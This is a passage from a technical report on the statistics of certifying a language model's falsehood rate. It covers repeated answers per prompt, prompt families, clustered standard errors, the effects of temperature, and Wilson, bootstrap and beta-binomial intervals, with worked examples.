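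Until the auditor has data from the system itself, 0.5 to 0.75 seems a reasonable planning guess for factual questions. Borrowing a value from another model is risky, because models repeat wrong answers on different questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### How many answers to draw

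If a new prompt cost no more than a repeated answer, one answer per prompt would be best. For a total of 5,000 answers, with ρ = 0.5 and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.00 percentage points for 100 prompts with 50 answers each, 0.46 for 500 with ten, 0.24 for 2,500 with two, and 0.20 for 5,000 with one. Mustahsan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their version of the formula. They add that once the auditor has used every available question, only repetition can improve precision.

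New prompts do cost more, though. Someone has to find or write the question, establish the true answer and check that the wording is clear. Let c be the cost of a prompt and a the cost of generating and grading one answer. The audit costs N(c + Ka). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(c + Ka) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One is ρaK, which grows with K, and the other is (1 − ρ)c/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

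K* = √[(c/a) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs 20 times as much as an answer, K* is about 4.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. The rule is older than language models. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to clinical trials, where the choice is between recruiting more patients and taking more measurements from each. In its example, a patient costs 60 and a measurement 10, and the formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. When the cost of each design is calculated separately, four measurements cost the least, at 8,400, compared with 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one.

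The 5,000-answer audit would cost $15,000 if each prompt cost $20 and each answer $1. The table shows what the same money buys with other values of K, again for a true rate of 2%.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 | Standard error, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 681 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 375 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

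At ρ = 0.5, drawing two to ten answers per prompt comes within 5% of the best result, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. At ρ = 0.9, ten answers per prompt are clearly too many. An auditor who doesn't know ρ is therefore better off drawing too few answers than too many.

The cost ratio depends mostly on how answers are graded. If an automatic grader compares each answer with a reference, an answer may cost a few cents and the ratio could be in the hundreds. If an expert has to check every claim in a long answer, grading may cost as much as writing the question. With a ratio of 1, K* is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and lower when ρ is higher, which in practice means one answer per prompt.

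Even then, it is worth repeating some prompts, because the auditor cannot estimate ρ otherwise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. In their data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, and five runs would have reduced the error only to 0.08. A pilot for a truthfulness audit will be less precise, because nearly all the information about ρ comes from the few prompts that produce a false answer. With a falsehood rate of 2%, a pilot of 200 prompts might contain five or ten such prompts.

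Small pilots also need the right estimator. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate of ρ for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Their formula uses the variance of the question averages as B, but that variance also includes W/K, which is substantial when there are few runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract W/K. An auditor who doesn't will overestimate ρ and draw too few repeats.

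The number of answers can differ between prompts. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Some researchers recommend far more repetition, usually because they want to compare two models. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness within questions typically outweighs differences between questions in such comparisons. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so most of B cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, while W remains. On a programming test with 164 questions, a question-by-question comparison can typically detect a difference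 of 8 percentage points with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points when many answers per question are averaged. A certificate compares one system's rate with a fixed threshold, so B does not cancel.

Repeated answers also help more when the claim covers only the prompts tested, as with a regulator's fixed list. B then drops out of the variance, leaving W/(NK), so doubling the number of answers per prompt halves the variance.

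### Setting the temperature to 0

At temperature 0 the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so W almost disappears. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against using temperature 0 to try to get a more precise estimate, and gives two examples with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token.

In the first example, the chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, questions with a chance above one half are always answered correctly, and the rest are always answered wrongly. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature does not make an audit with one answer per question more precise. It also stops repeated answers from reducing the variance, which they could have brought down towards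 1/12 at temperature 1.

In the second example, the chance of a correct answer ranges from 1/3 to 1. The average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because the chance of a correct answer is above one half for three quarters of the questions. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Worse, the audit at temperature 0 reports a falsehood rate of 25% for a system that gives its users false answers 33% of the time.

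The same thing can happen near a certificate's threshold, in either direction. System B is wrong 2% of the time on every prompt, so its most likely answer is always true, and an audit at temperature 0 would find no false answers. Another system might give the same false answer 60% of the time on 3% of prompts and be right otherwise. Its falsehood rate is 1.8% in normal use and 3% at temperature 0.

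Wang measured this trade-off on real models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from randomness within questions at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. Those figures come from comparisons between models, but they fit Miller's first example well. Wang also points out that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, while averaging several answers does not.

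If the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice test, the auditor can remove W without drawing repeated answers by using the model's probability for the correct token as the score. Miller shows that this is equivalent to drawing an unlimited number of answers at the original temperature. The method does not work when the model reasons in writing before it answers or when the answer is free text, and it requires an interface that provides the probabilities.

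Temperature 0 is the right setting for an audit if the service runs at temperature 0. ρ will then be close to 1, because answers to the same prompt will differ only through small variations in the server. A second answer to a sample of the prompts is enough to confirm this, and the rest of the budget should go to new prompts.

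## Related prompts, claims within one answer and turns in one session

A new prompt adds more information than another answer to an old one only if its errors are largely unrelated to the old prompt's errors. Errors are often substantially related across paraphrases of one question, questions about one document, claims from one answer and turns of one conversation.

### Prompt families

Prompts in a family can fail together for different reasons. Paraphrases and translations rely on the same piece of knowledge. Questions about one document may ask for different facts, but the model will tend to do worse on all of them if the document is long or technical.

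Miller measured the effect on three tests by computing each standard error twice. The naive version treats all n questions as independent. The clustered version is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over families (Σ within family (score − average score))²]

When errors are scattered across families, the differences within each family mostly cancel, so the totals stay small. Errors concentrated in a few families produce large totals, and squaring gives those totals heavy weight.

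| Test | Questions | Families | Questions per family | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions on each passage, while MGSM repeats mathematics problems in different languages. The last column is a rough estimate of ρ calculated from the other columns. The squared ratio is the design effect, so ρ = (ratio² − 1) / (m − 1) for families of m questions. This assumes families of equal size, and ρ would be lower if sizes vary a lot.

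The ratios differ partly because DROP has five times as many questions per passage as RACE-H, and partly because the model's results on questions about the same passage seem to be much more strongly correlated in DROP. The two causes matter about equally. The ratio would be about 1.5 if DROP had RACE-H's number of questions per passage but kept its own correlation, or if it had RACE-H's correlation but kept its own number of questions per passage. Together, the two causes leave DROP's 9,622 questions with about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

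Results on questions written from one template can cluster, like results on questions about one document. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) sent 17 models 270 impossible programming requests, such as ones naming a nonexistent software package. The largest model invented code for all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, so a 23rd would have added almost no information. Across all requests, differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%.

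Similar-looking prompts do not always fail together. The models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but they made up code for a correctly spelled fictional package 94% of the time. An auditor who grouped both kinds of request into one family because both contain a wrong package name would find a misleadingly low correlation.

### Errors that survive rewording and errors that do not

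How much a reworded prompt adds depends on whether the model's errors persist when the form of the question changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this with 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. They shuffled the answer options for the medical test Med-HALT, shuffled the worked examples that precede the question for TruthfulQA, and used a program to paraphrase the prompt for Wiki-FACTOR, which draws on Wikipedia. They scored the options by their probability under the model instead of sampling text, so random token choice did not affect the results.

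The table covers the largest model from each of six model families.

| Test | Standard deviation of accuracy across versions (points) | Questions on which the chosen option changed |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.75 to 1.32 | 17% to 23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 0.78 to 1.38 | 37% to 47% |
| Med-HALT | 0.23 to 0.62 | 31% to 61% |

On Med-HALT, five of the six models changed their choice on at least half of the questions, while their accuracy stayed almost the same. Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity. As with changes to the server set-up, new errors and corrections largely cancel out in the average.

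Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across versions. Llama 3 8B, for example, consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors like this imply a high ρ within a family of reworded prompts, because each new wording produces the same false answer. On Med-HALT, most errors appeared or disappeared when the order of the options changed. This implies a lower ρ, so each new version gives more information.

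The percentages in the table are not correlations, though. A question counts as changed if even one of its 20 or 50 versions led to a different choice, including a switch between wrong options that leaves the verdict the same. Models were wrong on roughly two thirds of Med-HALT questions, so many changes were probably switches between wrong options. The tests also varied different things, and shuffling options may affect a model's choices more than shuffling examples. The models are now old and had at most 30 billion parameters.

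Current models still make errors that depend on the exact version of a question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped in families of four, with each family built from a seed question. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every repeat of every variant correctly in only 85.8% of families.

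Suppose a family passes only if the model is right on all four tries at each of its four prompts. If each of these 16 answers were independently right 97% of the time, only 61% of families would pass. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors were concentrated in about a seventh of the families, with three or four false answers in each. The model could have got one prompt wrong on every try, or several prompts wrong once each. Only the second pattern would show that errors spread from prompt to prompt. The failure rates also do not apply to ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

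### The design effect for prompts within families

An audit with repeated answers and related prompts needs two correlations:

- ρ₁ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt.
- ρ₂ is the correlation between answers to two different prompts from the same family.

With K answers per prompt and M prompts per family, the design effect is

1 + (K − 1)ρ₁ + K(M − 1)ρ₂

Each answer shares its prompt with K − 1 other answers, and its family but not its prompt with K(M − 1) others. The formula adds up the answer's correlations with all of these. If ρ₂ is 0, it reduces to the formula for repeated answers alone.

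Suppose the 500 prompts in the 5,000-answer example are 100 questions, each worded five ways. With ten answers per prompt and an assumed ρ₁ of 0.5, the result depends on ρ₂ as follows.

| ρ₂ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 909 | 0.46 | 2.91% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 526 | 0.61 | 3.20% |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 286 | 0.83 | 3.62% |
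| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 | 1.00 | 3.96% |

The system passes the 3% threshold only in the top row, and a ρ₂ of 0.03 would be enough to make it fail. Such a small correlation has a large effect because each answer is related to 40 answers to the other wordings, but to only nine others to its own prompt.

An auditor can estimate ρ₂ with the same formula as ρ₁ if each pair of verdicts comes from two different prompts in the same family. When the falsehood rate is low, ρ₂ is roughly the chance that someone who received a false answer would receive another after rephrasing the question.

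However many wordings and repeats an auditor adds, one family never provides more information than 1/ρ₂ independent answers, which is 3.3 when ρ₂ is 0.3. A question from a new family is therefore more useful, if the budget allows it. If the auditor has run out of questions, new wordings usually help more than repeats, because ρ₂ is normally smaller than ρ₁. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite one analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite an experiment with GPT-4 as a grader, in which varying the order of the options instead of adding repeats raised agreement slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5%, at the same cost of $6.38.

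### Claims within one answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and an auditor may grade each one separately. The model generates every sentence with the earlier sentences as part of its input, so a false claim can lead to others. If an answer puts a medicine in the wrong class, the mechanism and side effects it goes on to describe will probably fit that class and not the medicine. Claims in one answer also share the difficulty of the question, even when none builds on another.

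This correlation affects how often users get an answer that contains a false claim. Suppose 2% of claims are false and every answer contains five claims. Then 9.6% of answers contain at least one false claim if the errors are independent, but only 2% do if the claims in each answer are either all true or all false. Users therefore cannot infer from the rate per claim alone how often an answer will be free of errors, so an auditor who grades claims should also report the percentage of answers with at least one false claim.

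Long answers can also dominate the result. If the auditor grades every claim, an answer with 40 claims counts eight times as much as one with five. Grading a fixed number of randomly chosen claims per answer avoids this and makes the clusters smaller. The auditor then has to report that the rate gives equal weight to each answer rather than to each claim.

### Turns in one session

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a test in which claims are grouped within answers, and answers within conversations. Its 950 seed questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers a seed question, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns.

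For the legal, research and medical questions, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per subject and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims. A grading program searched the web for the source the model had cited and checked whether it existed and supported the claim. For programming, the program graded each of the 600 answers as a whole, because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined elsewhere in the answer.

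Average hallucination rates ranged from 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85% for GPT-5-nano. A true claim with a wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so these are not the falsehood rates an audit would measure.

On legal, research and medical questions, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they checked how many wrong references from the first turn came back later. In the research conversations, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). Across all seven models checked, it was 7.4% (137 of 1,860). The two models with the fewest wrong references repeated the largest shares of them. If that holds more widely, errors within a session may be more strongly correlated in systems good enough for a certificate, but seven models are too few to tell.

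Repeated references are direct evidence that errors carry over, but they do not show how much of the rise comes from this carryover. The count would miss new false claims that result from a wrong reference but never cite it again. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail. In programming conversations, which moved from broad requests such as building an application to narrow ones such as fixing a function, the rate fell from turn to turn. An auditor could separate the two explanations by asking the same follow-up question twice, once after the model's own earlier answers and once after corrected ones.

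An audit that uses only single questions may misestimate the error rate of a service whose users hold long conversations. The auditor needs to sample turns in proportion to how often users reach them.

Fan and colleagues describe their 1,500 claims as enough for a reliable estimate, but the claims come from only 100 conversations. The table shows how many independent claims they would be equivalent to at two assumed correlations. These values are illustrative because the study does not report ρ. The last column is for a hypothetical system with 2% false claims.

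| Assumed ρ between any two claims in a conversation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper 95% limit at an observed 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1,500 | 2.71% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 625 | 3.10% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 288 | 3.62% |

Two claims in one answer are probably more closely related than two claims from different turns. The nested formula can allow for this. With K = 5 claims per answer, M = 3 answers per conversation, and correlations of ρ₁ = 0.3 within an answer and ρ₂ = 0.1 between turns, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.2, and the effective sample size is 469. That is ample for comparing models whose rates differ by 20 points, but too small for certifying a rate of 2% against a threshold of 3%.

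### Choosing the cluster

Answers belong to prompts, prompts to families and families to broader topics, so an auditor could cluster at any of these levels. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and, in an experiment, on how they assigned treatments. They object that the usual justification for clustering, that errors within a group are correlated, doesn't limit which groupings to use, because economic data are correlated by region, age and sex, and nobody clusters by all of them. If researchers first sampled groups from a larger population of groups, they should cluster by group, because that population includes groups they did not see.

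For an audit of one configuration, the rule is to cluster at the highest level at which the auditor drew units independently.

| How the auditor obtained the questions | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Drew 500 questions at random from a log of user questions | Question |
| Drew 100 questions at random and wrote four paraphrases of each | Original question |
| Drew 50 documents and wrote ten questions about each | Document |
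| Drew 100 users and took all of their questions | User |
| Drew 100 opening questions and held a three-turn conversation from each | Conversation |

The top row holds even though the 500 questions will include many on medicine or history, and errors within a subject may well be correlated, because each question entered the sample independently. Another draw might have included more medical questions, and the ordinary differences between questions already account for that.

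Clustering at too high a level is also a mistake, because it can make confidence intervals too wide. Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million units in 100 groups, drew units completely at random and estimated the effect of a treatment that helped in half of the groups and harmed in the other half. In one sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 samples, intervals based on the ordinary standard error were accurate, while the clustered ones were much too wide. Clustered errors allow for groups missing from the sample, but here every group was included. By the same logic, an auditor who covers every subject listed on a certificate, and draws questions at random within each, should not treat the subjects as clusters.

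Clustering at a higher level also leaves fewer clusters, and a standard error based on few clusters tends to be too small. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found a similar problem for texts grouped by author. Accurate intervals required both the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom, which account for how few independent units are used to estimate the spread.

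Most published tests don't draw their questions at random, so the rule gives no clear answer for them. If five people each wrote 100 questions, the auditor could treat the questions as independent or treat each writer as a cluster. Clustering unnecessarily could reject a good system, while wrongly assuming independence could certify a bad one. For a public certificate, the more cautious course is to cluster by the common origin that seems most likely to produce shared errors. If that leaves only a handful of clusters, the auditor should limit the claim to the questions tested.

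### Overlapping clusters and what to record

Some groups overlap without one containing the other. An auditor might draw 60 topics from an encyclopedia, write questions about each and spread the runs over 50 dates. Answers can then share errors because they concern the same topic or because they were collected on the same date, for instance when the provider's search engine was faulty that day. Clustering by topic alone does not account for errors shared across topics on the same date.

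A standard solution is to compute the clustered variance three times and combine the results:

variance = variance by topic + variance by date − variance by topic and date together

The subtraction is necessary because the other two terms both include pairs of answers that share topic and date. The method needs many topics and many dates. With only five dates, the auditor should report the rate for each date and restrict the claim to the period tested. The auditor should also assign questions to dates at random, because if all the medical questions run on Monday, the effect of the topic can't be separated from the effect of the date.

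Overlaps also arise when prompts have several origins. For example, prompts A and B may come from one document, while C is a translation of B. Merging all three into one cluster is safe, but enough such links would put most of the audit in a single cluster. It is better to avoid the overlap by translating every question or none.

The auditor cannot always foresee which groups will matter, so recording where each observation came from is safer than storing a single cluster label.

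| What to record | What it allows the auditor to rebuild |
|---|---|
| Original question, type of rewording, language | Paraphrases and translations |
| Source document, template, writer | Families with a common origin |
| Topic, from a list fixed before the run | Topics |
| Session, turn number, full conversation so far | Sessions and errors that carry over |
| Answer, position of each claim in it | Claims within an answer |
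| Date, time, model version, settings | Run dates and configurations |
| Grader of each claim or answer | Errors shared by one grader |
| What the auditor drew at random, and from which list | The right level for clustering |

The last entry is the easiest to forget and the hardest to reconstruct, because the answers contain no record of how the questions were chosen. The records also matter if the auditor grades only part of the data or runs a pilot to estimate the correlations. Miller advises drawing whole clusters for this purpose. If a pilot takes one question from each of 50 documents, no two questions are about the same document, so the auditor cannot use it to estimate ρ₂.

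## Computing the interval and deciding whether the system passes

Once the answers are graded and grouped into clusters, the auditor computes an interval for the falsehood rate and compares its upper limit with the threshold. The available methods give almost the same interval when an audit contains many clusters and many false answers. But a system good enough for a certificate gives few false answers, often to a handful of prompts, and then the choice of method can decide whether it passes.

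### The cluster-robust standard error

Suppose the 100 false answers in the 5,000-answer example come from these prompts.

| False answers out of ten | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 449 |
| 1 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 |

With prompts as clusters, the clustered (or cluster-robust) standard error that Miller computed for families of questions becomes

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

where n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the number of false answers to prompt i, and x̄ is the average per prompt, here 0.2. The sum is 449 × 0.2² + 42 × 0.8² + 4 × 1.8² + 5 × 9.8² = 538, so the standard error is √538 / 5,000, or 0.46 percentage points. The upper limit is 2% + 1.96 × 0.464, or 2.91%.

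The naive formula uses 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 98 in place of 538. The design effect is therefore 538 / 98, or about 5.5, which corresponds to a correlation ρ₁ of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt.

Now suppose that the 500 prompts also form 50 families of ten, for instance because the auditor wrote ten questions about each of 50 documents, and that answers to different prompts in the same family have a correlation ρ₂ of 0.1.

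1. Each answer shares its prompt with 9 others, which adds 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 to the design effect.
2. It shares its family, but not its prompt, with 90 others, which adds 90 × 0.1 = 9.
3. The design effect is 1 + 4.5 + 9 = 14.5, and the effective sample size is 5,000 / 14.5, or 345.
4. The standard error is √(0.0196 / 345), or 0.75 points.
5. The upper limit is 2% + 1.96 × 0.754, or 3.48%.

| Clustering | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Upper limit |
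|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 2.39% |
| By prompt | 5.5 | 909 | 0.46 | 2.91% |
| By prompt and family | 14.5 | 345 | 0.75 | 3.48% |

When the calculation accounts for the families, the interval runs from 0.52% to 3.48%, so the system no longer passes at 3%. The audit is inconclusive, because the system's rate could be below or above 3%. The auditor needs new families, because even unlimited repeats of the same prompts would raise the effective sample size only from 345 to 357.

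The auditor should decide in advance when to stop collecting data. A system whose true rate is exactly at the threshold should pass about 2.5% of the time when the audit uses a two-sided 95% interval. If the auditor also checks halfway through, and stops early when the system passes, that chance rises to about 4%.

### Why low rates need a different interval

The five prompts in the table that always failed contribute 480 of the 538. Another random sample might easily have contained three such prompts, or seven. The observed rate would be 1.6% with three and 2.4% with seven, and the upper limits would be 2.33% and 3.46%. A sample that happens to contain fewer of these prompts therefore makes the system look better and the audit look more precise.

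The same problem affects independent answers. Suppose an auditor collects 500 independent answers from a system whose true falsehood rate is 3%. With the normal formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors, the upper limit falls below 3% if the sample contains nine or fewer false answers. This happens 6.7% of the time, more than twice the intended 2.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 test results for each rate with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over all success rates, and the normal formula does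 worst near 0 and 1, where a certified system would be.

The Wilson interval corrects this by using the standard error that would apply at each candidate rate, instead of the one at the observed rate. It includes every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observation. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the system with a true rate of 3%, the Wilson limit falls below 3% only if it gives seven or fewer false answers, which happens 1.7% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for independent questions.

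For clustered answers, the auditor can put the effective sample size in place of n. In the running example, with clustering by prompt, n is 909 and the upper limit is

(0.02 + 0.0021 + 0.0093) / 1.0042 = 3.13%

So the system fails even when we ignore the families. Its pass at 2.91% depended on the normal approximation. When we account for the families, the Wilson limit is 4.09%. An observed rate of 2% would pass only if the effective sample size were at least 1,118. That would take 163 families of ten prompts with ten answers per prompt, or 213 such families with one answer per prompt. The second plan needs more questions but only 2,130 answers.

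The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated from the binomial probabilities of each possible number of false answers. Its upper limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% probability of getting the observed number of false answers or fewer. If answers are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. With an effective sample size of 909, its upper limit is about 3.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval's.

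Kaur advises against computing the exact interval from an effective sample size. The exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size usually isn't a whole number and reproduces only the variance of the clustered data. The Wilson interval fits the correction better because it uses only the rate and the variance. Both intervals still depend on a good estimate of the design effect. If a sample misses the prompts that always fail, the estimates of both the failure rate and the design effect will be too low. An auditor can guard against this by agreeing beforehand on a minimum value of ρ from other data and using the audit's own estimate only if it is higher.

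The confidence level can also change the verdict. Certification requires only an upper limit, so an auditor might choose a one-sided 95% limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. With clustering by prompt, the Wilson limit is then 2.92% and the system passes. A one-sided limit is legitimate, but the true rate exceeds it in 5% of audits instead of 2.5%. The auditor should choose the method, the confidence level and how to cluster the data before seeing the results.

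### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap draws new samples from the data to estimate how much a result would vary. For the running example, a computer draws 500 prompts at random from the 500 tested, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten answers to each prompt it draws and calculates the falsehood rate. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these rates are the endpoints of the interval. If the prompts belong to families, the computer must draw whole families instead of individual prompts.

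The interval depends on what the bootstrap draws. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) simulated a model that gives the right label 70% of the time. The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated tests, each with 200 prompts and five answers per prompt.

| What the computer draws | 95% intervals containing the true rate | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, keeping all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
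| Prompts, then five answers from each with replacement | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Prompts, then one answer from each | 100% | 12.7 |
| Prompts, reduced to their most common answer | 0% | 8.9 |

Redrawing the answers within each prompt makes the interval too wide because each prompt's average already varies with the model's random choices, and redrawing counts that variation again. Scoring only the most common answer measures the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of a single answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on every two-way question, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

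The correlation in this simulation was 0.025, far below the 0.5 to 0.75 that seems plausible for factual questions. A higher correlation would make the first three rows more alike. The normal formula, applied to the averages per prompt, did as well as the bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage and a width within a tenth of a point of the bootstrap's. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, while Indeed prefers it because the same procedure works for more complicated measures.

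Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. This is compatible with Indeed's result, because Indeed's 200 prompts produced about 300 wrong answers, while many of Bowyer and colleagues' tests had 30 questions or fewer. At a 2% falsehood rate, an audit with hundreds of prompts can resemble those small tests, because only a few prompts fail. If no answers are false, every resample also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

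### When there are few clusters

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured how the bootstrap performs as the number of clusters falls. Its two experiments used sets of 100 school mathematics problems drawn from different numbers of templates, and sets of 40 programming tasks drawn from different numbers of software projects. In both, the correct score was known from the full pool of problems.

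| Problems in each set | Clusters | Nominal 95% intervals that contained the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 programming tasks | 8 projects | 91% |
| | 4 projects | 82% |
| | 2 projects | 53% |
| | 1 project | 0% |

With a single project, every resample is the same, so the interval has no width.

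The simplest correction replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, using one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.09 for 20, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5. In the running example with 50 families, it raises the upper limit from 3.48% to 3.52%. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes this correction as standard practice in economics, but the correction accounts only for the number of clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) identifies a further problem when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest, which an audit can avoid by taking the same number of prompts from every document.

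More elaborate methods adjust the standard error for its expected bias, as the CR2 correction does, or use the wild cluster bootstrap. To test a candidate rate such as 3%, a simple version of the wild bootstrap calculates the difference between each cluster's total and the total that rate predicts. It then randomly flips the signs of these differences, cluster by cluster, and checks how often the result is as extreme as the real one. Five clusters allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the test can produce only a few distinct p-values. None of these methods provides information about kinds of documents missing from the sample.

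Another option is to estimate the correlation from other data. In the mathematics experiment, the study estimated ρ at 0.74 from 15 separate questions and their variants. For ten templates with ten problems each, this gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the naive standard error must be multiplied by 2.8, which raises it from 3.4 to 9.4 points. The observed standard deviation of scores across such sets was 9.2 points. Intervals widened this way contained the correct score 93% to 98% of the time for mathematics and 94% to 95% for programming, even with tasks from a single project.

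The systems made many errors in these tests, and the borrowed ρ came from the same model or from other systems on the same tasks. On the programming tasks, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 between systems, a tenfold difference. The correction also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For ten templates, intervals for that score contained the correct value only 76% of the time. The share of prompts with at least one false answer is the same kind of measure, so an auditor who reports it should calculate ρ from that measure instead of reusing the value for single answers.

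### Modelling how prompts differ

The methods so far need only an average and a variance. A statistical model describes the whole pattern of failures, so it can make better use of a small sample if the description is right.

The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a falsehood rate μ and a correlation ρ, the parameters are

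a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The number of false answers to a prompt then follows a binomial distribution with that prompt's failure rate. The auditor finds the values of μ and ρ that best fit the counts, and the interval for μ accounts for the uncertainty about ρ.

In their clustered simulations, Bowyer and colleagues generated questions in groups with different success rates. Neither the naive nor the cluster-robust normal interval contained the true rate often enough in small samples. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. It draws many pairs of μ and ρ from a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and gives more weight to pairs that make the observed counts likely. Their prior treats all falsehood rates as equally plausible and has a median ρ of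 0.59, close to the values measured on factual questions.

The comparison favours this model somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same distributions as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true success rates without adjusting the prior, Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as normal-approximation intervals.

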